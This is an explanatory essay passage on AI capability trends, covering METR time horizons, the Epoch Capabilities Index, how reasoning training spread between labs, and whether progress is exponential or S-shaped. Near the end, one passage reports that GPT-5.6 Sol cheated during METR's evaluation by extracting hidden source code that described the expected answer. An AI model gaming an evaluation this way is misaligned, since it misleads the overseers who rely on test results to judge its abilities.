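If the deep explanation is right, each advance spreads to other areas at no extra cost, whereas under the contingent one, capabilities can rise just as broadly only while developers can pay for training in every area. The experiments with robots and mathematics suggest a mixture, in which advances do transfer but how much depends a lot on what the model has already learned.

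### Time horizons in different domains

A single curve for all of AI would also require different abilities to improve at similar speeds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) checked this by applying its time-horizon measure to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's driver-assistance software. The figures are for the best systems of roughly early 2025.

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
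|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | not directly comparable | about 20 months |

Computer use was far behind but improving about as fast. At one doubling every four months, a 50-fold gap equals a little under two years of progress, which fits METR's estimate that the domain was about two years behind. Part of the gap may have come from inaccurate mouse clicks. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to them.

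Self-driving doesn't fit well with the view that all areas follow a single curve. Its doubling time of 20 months means growth of about 50% a year, compared with an eightfold increase for a doubling time of four months. Yet Tesla adopted transformers early, and Karpathy was running its AI work when he wrote his thread about consolidation. A car has to react at once using its onboard computer, which probably makes it harder to benefit from larger models and longer reasoning. METR also had to measure self-driving differently, so the comparison of growth rates is rough.

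METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its sample probably favours areas where AI is improving quickly. People tend to build benchmarks for things that AI is about to get better at, and benchmark tasks take little effort to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. The sample includes almost nothing from nursing or management, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. For several benchmarks, METR had only overall scores and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On its current time-horizon page, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

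Doubling times are similar in software, mathematics and computer use, which could be because advances carry over between them or because the same labs spent their growing budgets on all three.

### How reasoning training spread between labs

Reasoning training is the best recent example of an advance that did spread. OpenAI introduced it to the public in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make those chains more productive. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 about 74%.

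Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this advance in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models, used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, the science test, and around 10 across the benchmarks and model pairs they examined, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training itself, however, probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

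These estimates are rough, partly because outsiders have to guess which ordinary model a reasoning model came from. They also combine the effect of a reasoning model's training with the effect of the extra computation it spends on each answer. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, the two contributed about equally. Extended thinking made its answers 10 to 20 times longer, so part of the gain requires extra computation every time the model runs.

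Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on these tests, but that depends on how large the transformer's gain was. A tenfold gain from reasoning training is slightly more than the 7.2-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues inferred for the transformer from historical data, but far less than the several hundredfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2023 models.

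Only about 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Mathematics gained the most, while creative writing and locating photographs gained very little. Tasks with answers that a computer can check are easier to train on, and people also turn them into benchmarks most often, so the 10% probably understates the share of real work that saw essentially no improvement.

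Within about five months of o1's release, several competitors had a version of the biggest algorithmic advance in years, even though OpenAI hid o1's full chains of reasoning and did not publish its training recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1, and Google followed in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics, along with the model's parameters and a description of the method. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February.

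Shared methods probably made this easier, because DeepSeek already had a strong pretrained transformer, V3, and could apply reinforcement learning to it without designing a new kind of network. But o1 also proved that the idea worked. That may have been the most valuable thing rivals learned from o1, and they would have learned it whatever architecture o1 used.

Some ways of copying also transfer less than others. Distillation from a stronger model is cheap, but in experiments by Huan and colleagues it damaged other abilities. Even good copying mainly helps the labs that are behind. The leading lab moves faster only if the others discover things that it lacks and can use. This happens, at least among labs that publish. For example, the reinforcement learning procedure that Huan and colleagues describe as standard came from DeepSeek.

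The leading labs are close together on broader measures too. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another on their capability scale. That is a little over four months of progress at the usual rate of 0.55 points a year.

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not very far behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, as measured by the ECI. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models, most of which are open, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The two averages cover different groups, since the first includes American open models such as Meta's Llama. Both may understate the lag in everyday use if open developers concentrate on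 well-known benchmarks.

Even a seven-month lag is short compared with the years that computer vision took to adopt the transformer. Advances seem to spread much faster between labs that build the same kind of product than between fields. As a result, each lab also gains less from an expensive discovery, because its rivals may have something similar before the next model is ready.

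## What do benchmark trends show?

In recent years, loss has fallen slowly, the ECI has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year, and METR's time horizon has doubled every few months, so progress across the same models can look incremental, linear or exponential. These measures mostly rank models in the same order, but equal gains on one can be unequal gains on another.

### Loss

Progress looks least dramatic when measured by loss. In the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to modern transformers, the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.093. Doubling the compute cuts this part by about 6%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has historically, the halving takes a little over five years.

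Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2.9 and the floor is 1.9, as in their fit. At first, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5.5%. Five years later, with more than a thousand times the compute, the loss is 2.42 and the probability is 8.9%. A model at the floor would reach only 15%.

This looks incremental, although the remaining loss falls by the same 12% every year, which is exponential decay.

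### Why every percentage score ends in an S-curve

In their *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how similar the benchmark's questions are in difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The table shows an invented example in which α is 4 and capability rises by 0.55 every year.

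| Year | C − D | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 1% |
| 1 | −0.55 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 99% |

The scores alone would show a tenfold rise, then two years of rapid gains, then a plateau, even though capability rose at the same speed throughout.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, went through most of this curve in 14 months. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. In between, Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models. They warned that this estimate probably overstated the difficulty, because nearly all the scores lay on the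 flat part of the curve, where it is hard to tell how soon the steep part will come.

Scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI systems into unfamiliar puzzle environments, rose even faster. The best verified score was 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in late July and 63% in early September. Progress sped up from about 7 points a month to about 24, but this may just be the steep part of an S-curve. The odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%), which the formula above suggests tracking, roughly tripled every month in both periods. Three scores are too few to be sure.

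Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored the 63% with the foundation's standard setup, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a setup designed for OpenAI's models. The foundation added that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

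Once a benchmark stops distinguishing between models, researchers write a harder one, and the next S-curve begins. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced a test covering eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. To measure a long-run trend, researchers need some way to join these curves.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins them

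The ECI is a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but they can still be compared because models released in between were scored on tests that overlap with both. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the researchers set both using WinoGrande, an old common-sense test.

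The fitting procedure doesn't use release dates or compute, so the straight-line rise of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) is not built into the method. Epoch AI's recent estimates put the rise at 14 to 15 points a year on the ECI's own scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

A straight line here does not mean modest progress. In the formula, each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, so linear growth in the index is exponential growth in the odds. Ho and colleagues also found that capability closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). Their fitted conversion is

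time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The estimated time horizon is 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own measurements. A rise of 0.55 units over about a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

### The speed-up of 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of roughly 8. This is the clearest acceleration in the general capability data. Language and vision researchers had already been using transformers for years, so simply adopting the architecture is unlikely to have caused it. Reasoning training fits the date better, but OpenAI released o1 five months after the estimated change. The exact month is uncertain because the data are noisy, and labs may have used similar training before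 they announced it.

The timing counts against the simple story that AI moved onto a new curve as soon as everyone used the same design, but convergence may still have had an effect. The ECI compares general-purpose models on common tests, and nobody can put the separate translation, vision and speech systems of 2016 on the same scale. If progress sped up when the fields converged, the index would not show it. Shared methods may also have helped indirectly, by making reasoning training easier to copy.

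The "double exponential" would also require the rate to keep rising after 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, so its own trend shows no sign of a continued rise. The labs' internal figures are higher. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 for OpenAI's version of the index.

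The strongest evidence of a second speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

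Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more caveats from METR: growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index favours tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly examine the case. A second speed-up at one leading lab seems fairly likely, but the best public models show at most a slight one.

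### How METR measures a time horizon

METR calculates a time horizon in five steps.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can grade.
2. Pay skilled people to attempt them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where no such times exist, estimate the length.
3. Let the AI model attempt each task several times, and record each attempt as a success or a failure.
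4. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length, and read off the length at which it crosses 50%.
5. Plot this length against the model's release date on a logarithmic axis, and fit a straight line through the best models of their time.

The curve in the fourth step is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, doubling the length of a task from 12 to 24 hours lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%. The same model needs tasks as short as 71 minutes to succeed 80% of the time.

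METR compares its task lengths to the time a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project would need. A time horizon of 12 hours does not mean that people can hand over 12-hour jobs and expect them to be done, or that the AI works for 12 hours. Models usually finish much faster than people.

The table shows selected results. The figures down to Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January. In March, METR corrected a statistical error that had raised the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes that correction.

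| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
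| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | very wide, near the limit of the test |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |

The intervals are too wide to rank neighbouring models, but GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of about 90, more than any plausible error could explain.

The doubling time depends on where the line starts.

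| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row still uses the old results for models from before 2023. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, close to the figure in the middle row.

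The fastest estimate should be treated with some caution. METR's measurements barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then rose twelvefold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trend line that starts in 2024 begins right after the flat stretch, which makes it steeper. The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the same models now seem to have improved faster.

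The growth rate also depends on what models are allowed to do during the test. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out intermediate steps. Under this restriction, models such as GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019. Much of the rapid growth on METR's test must therefore come from models getting better at using long chains of reasoning and tools.

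### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

A long task usually has many steps, and an error in any of them can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be 693 steps long, yet a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) uses this argument to show that tiny gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length, so if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, task length grows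 exponentially.

This explains the shape of METR's trend better than its speed. If errors per step fell only as fast as the remaining loss, by 12% a year, the time horizon would double about every five years. Adding a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would shorten that to about three years. To match METR's trend, the error rate has to halve every few months. Models must therefore be improving much faster at the steps that matter for these tasks than at predicting text in general.

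The model of independent steps also doesn't quite match METR's data. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, that would be nearly four hours, but METR's fitted value is about 70 minutes, probably because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Steps also aren't really independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes, though models can also detect and correct errors.

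### Does the conversion to human time create the exponential?

*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique from December 2025, argues that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from its method. The author took only each model's overall accuracy, ignored which tasks it had solved, assumed a β of 0.7 for every model, and still recovered the trend. A commenter pointed out how small the differences in accuracy are. On the older version of the test, the figures were roughly these:

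| Model | Overall accuracy | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 138 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 min |

In this comparison, a gain of nine percentage points in accuracy corresponds to a threefold increase in time horizon, so the same year of progress could look disappointing on a plot of accuracy.

A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, partly agreed, saying that the horizon grows exponentially because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores rise at a roughly linear rate. But the employee showed that the trend does not depend on the particular S-shaped curve, since a quite different curve also gave an exponential trend. One of the METR paper's authors added that not all other benchmarks produce such a trend, because many cover too narrow a range of task lengths and, on some, length predicts difficulty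 for AI poorly. The author also thought it was natural to measure complexity on a logarithmic scale, because a complex task consists of several simpler ones, each with smaller parts of its own.

I think the reply mostly succeeds. The conversion does turn a straight line into an exponential, but the straight line was an empirical finding. Scores could have stalled, or models could have failed at long and short tasks equally often. Whatever scale is used, models now succeed at tasks that take people hours about as often as they once did at tasks that take minutes.

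The data cannot show that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as capable. A METR researcher explains that doubling the horizon does not double how much work people can automate. A person may have to step in half as often, but each failure is more complicated to fix.

The critique's other complaint, about sample size, is stronger. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and the test contained only 14 tasks of that length. The tasks' topics were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which some labs were deliberately working on. A lab that improved at a few kinds of task could therefore raise its score substantially without trying to.

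### Where the measurements reach their limits

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1. The test has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours, and METR has timed human attempts for only five of the 31. These limits affect the estimate for Opus 4.6. In a March 2026 METR analysis, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might reduce it by roughly another 25 to 40%, though that figure is very uncertain.

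If METR counts Opus 4.6 as having solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, including the few it failed, the model's estimated time horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though its score has improved. Those failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses the 50% success mark at a longer task length.

Models have also begun to cheat. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

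The doubling time is much more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data are not enough to test for this.

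METR published a new version that same month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success requires judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of them useful.

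Data from real work point to the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed its own research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is far below the 16 hours or more on METR's test, but the doubling time of about five months is similar. The 80% horizon, extrapolated from the same figures, rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This calculation is rough because it uses two data points per month, and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

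In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam emphasises the 80% level and concludes that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than the well-known charts imply. The 50% figures don't support that conclusion, but the 80% level is probably more relevant for work whose results people have to rely on.

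## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

An S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential, so a trend can be well on its way to a plateau before the data show it. When a logistic curve, the standard kind of S-curve, has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential it started on, and its percentage growth rate has also fallen by 10%. At the inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling, it is half as high as the exponential and its percentage growth rate is half what it was at the start.

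One of the METR paper's main authors says the error bars on time horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. A single measurement may therefore fail to distinguish an exponential from an S-curve until the curve has reached its inflection point, though a series of measurements would do better. The ceiling is even harder to estimate, and METR warns that if the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates.

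### An inflection in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted S-curves anyway, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used METR's results for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their simpler curve is

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit has its inflection on 6 June 2025. If that is right, the time horizon was still growing when the paper came out in February 2026, but by fewer minutes each month.

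The date depends heavily on how they fitted the curve. They minimised the squared error in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A curve that predicts half of METR's 5.4-minute estimate for GPT-4 adds about 7 to the sum of squared errors, while one that misses the 173-minute estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a tenth adds about 300. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model.

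Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model, which multiplies a curve for an AI model's basic abilities by a curve for reasoning. They tried S-curves, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made by joining polynomials) for the two parts. The last column shows the square root of the error they report.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 27 | 5 min |
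| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 min |
| Two-part model with splines | 512 | 23 min |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 min |

The simple S-curve looks by far the best, but it is the only one of the five that the researchers fitted by minimising this error. They fitted the two-part models to the record of which tasks each AI system solved. The last row shows that the choice of fitting method matters a lot. Two exponentials can come very close to METR's single one if the reasoning part is negligible, so the difference between 54 and 18 minutes probably reflects the fitting method more than the shape of the curve.

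Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They also point out that they measured every error on the same 15 models they used for fitting, and that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's exponential. They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible, and say the possibility of a plateau deserves attention. The ICML conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the aim stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

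### How later models compare with the simple curve

The paper does not state the ceiling of the simple curve, but METR's data allow a rough estimate. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection. On the task suite that Ge and colleagues used, METR measured 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Half the ceiling should therefore be around 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling around 200. A curve with a ceiling slightly above 200 and the same inflection date reproduces the paper's reported error quite closely. It also gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 20 seconds instead of 5.4 minutes, but this large miss hardly affects an error measured in squared minutes.

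METR published the first result above this ceiling in December 2025, before the paper came out. It estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268. The interval includes 200 minutes, so that result alone does not refute the curve. But Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both came out in November, and a curve fitted to both would have had a higher ceiling. METR's warning about small differences in the data applies here.

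Comparing the curve with later models requires an adjustment because METR switched to a larger task suite in January 2026. The switch raised the estimates for Opus 4.5 by 11%, for o3 by 29% and for GPT-5 by 55%. A ceiling of 200 minutes on the old tasks might therefore correspond to about 220 to 310 minutes on the new ones.

| Model | 50% time horizon, new tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed ceiling | about 220 to 310 min | |
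| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |
| GPT-5.2 | about 360 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 min | about 318 to 3,960 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 960 min | |

Opus 4.5's horizon is close to the ceiling, but Opus 4.6's is far above it, and even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is about level with the highest plausible value for the ceiling. That interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a METR researcher. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-5.2 and says Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long.

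Opus 4.6's figure is uncertain. It drops to 431 minutes without the public tasks, mainly because excluding them removes a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried other reasonable curves relating task length to success, and some lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Either correction alone leaves Opus 4.6 well above the ceiling. Several corrections together might not, but they overlap, and some would also lower the figures for earlier models. Mythos Preview's figure is higher still, so the simple S-curve has almost certainly failed.

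METR's long-run exponential did not predict very well either. Cotra calculated in January 2026 that it implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours, and gave a one in five chance that the figure would be below about 15. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a month later, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 that spring. Cotra now considers her forecast much too conservative, though she does not take the 12 hours literally. Lee thinks nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact, and quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

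### Why stacked S-curves can look exponential

The two-part model is the more interesting of the two, because it offers a reason why growth might stop. Ge and colleagues write it as

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is an S-curve for the base model, which covers pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and r is an S-curve for reasoning. For a model without reasoning training, the second bracket is 1. They multiply the two parts because reasoning needs a strong base model and then makes that model much more useful. In their fit, the base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released a preview of o1, and the reasoning curve reaches its own on 6 June 2026.

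Suppose three breakthroughs arrive two years apart, and their gains multiply. Each eventually makes AI ten times as capable, and its gain follows an S-curve. The inflections come in years 2, 4 and 6.

| Year | Capability | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.0-fold |
| 3 | 19 | 3.0-fold |
| 4 | 63 | 3.3-fold |
| 5 | 185 | 2.9-fold |
| 6 | 541 | 2.9-fold |
| 7 | 891 | 1.6-fold |
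| 8 | 984 | 1.1-fold |

Capability roughly triples every year for five years, so the total looks exponential. Each breakthrough starts to raise capability as the previous one levels off. No breakthrough follows the third, so growth almost stops within two years. A fourth breakthrough with its inflection in year 8 would have kept the tripling going.

Ge and colleagues argue that extrapolating METR's trend amounts to predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, as they have for the past decade, though this isn't guaranteed. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely.

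They also prove a theorem about products of S-curves, though it describes a slightly different case. It takes k curves with evenly spaced inflections:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Before the first inflection, all k curves are growing exponentially, so f grows like e^(kx). Each time one of them levels off, the product loses one of its sources of growth. Between x = 0 and the last inflection, f is roughly

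exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and its growth rate is about k − x/α. With three curves, the rate therefore falls from 3 to 2 to 1, and then to zero once the last curve has levelled off.

As Ge and colleagues note, the theorem describes exponential growth that slows throughout the middle phase. It slows because all k technologies contribute from the start, as though reasoning training had already been improving GPT-2. The invented example avoids this because each breakthrough has almost no effect before it arrives. The fitted model works the same way, since its reasoning part begins at 1. In both cases growth stops if there are no more breakthroughs, but the mathematics can't determine when, so the date of June 2026 comes entirely from the fit.

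That fit is based on little data. At most seven of the 15 models had reasoning training, and the newest came out more than six months before the estimated inflection. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated the part of the reasoning curve after the inflection using only data from before it, and they give no margin of error for the inflection date.

### What the two-part model has got right or wrong so far

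The two-part model and METR's exponential make similar predictions until about 3 July 2026, so earlier results can't be used to choose between them, though they can show that both were too low. Doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes every 196 days would give about four and a half hours by the end of March 2026, or perhaps five to seven on the new tasks, but METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

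Stacked S-curves could still fit the data with a higher ceiling and a later inflection for reasoning, or with a third component. But if the last inflection moves whenever a better model appears, the idea becomes hard to refute and of little use for forecasting.

Nobody has yet tested the predicted plateau properly. METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated so often. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to show its effect on AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Kinniment and colleagues updated the time horizons in November but used different tasks, so a fair comparison would first require putting the older models and the fitted curve on the new scale.

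Even with good measurements, the two models would be hard to tell apart this early. If time horizons had stopped growing on 3 July, METR's long-run trend would be only 1.9 times as high as the actual figure at the end of 2026, a gap about the size of a normal error bar. By the end of 2027, the trend would be nearly seven times as high.

Other measures are indirect evidence against a plateau. The ECI was still rising at its usual rate in September 2026, and METR's investigation at Anthropic found signs of a speed-up there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a blog post about that investigation, acknowledges that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Another breakthrough in a stacked model would also look like a single jump, so these figures count against a plateau in 2026 but not against the theory behind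 it.

Naam's 80% figures for OpenAI's own research tasks suggest the opposite. But they still show growth, just slower than a forecast predicted, and those tasks measure something different from METR's.

### Four trends that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses item response theory, a method that test designers have used since the 1960s. If some students take an easy exam and others a hard one, their raw marks are not comparable, so the method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In the common version, the chance of a correct answer is σ(α(C − D)), the same formula that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores. Here C is the student's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Epoch AI also uses this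 version to combine several mathematics benchmarks.

In the reanalysis, AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty increases with the logarithm of the time it takes people, but it also includes a random term, because some two-hour tasks are much harder than others. METR's standard method has no separate term for that variation. The author then modeled ability as a function of release date and tried four shapes for the curve. Ability is on a logarithmic scale of task length, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in time horizon.

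All four shapes fit the data about equally well. When the author tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit, the scores differed by at most about 6 points. But the shapes imply very different dates for when models will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month, or at tasks that take 125 years, a threshold taken from a forecast of when AI could automate coding.

| Trend in ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
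|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic (superexponential) | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law (can be either, or slower) | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating (S-curve) | almost never | almost never |

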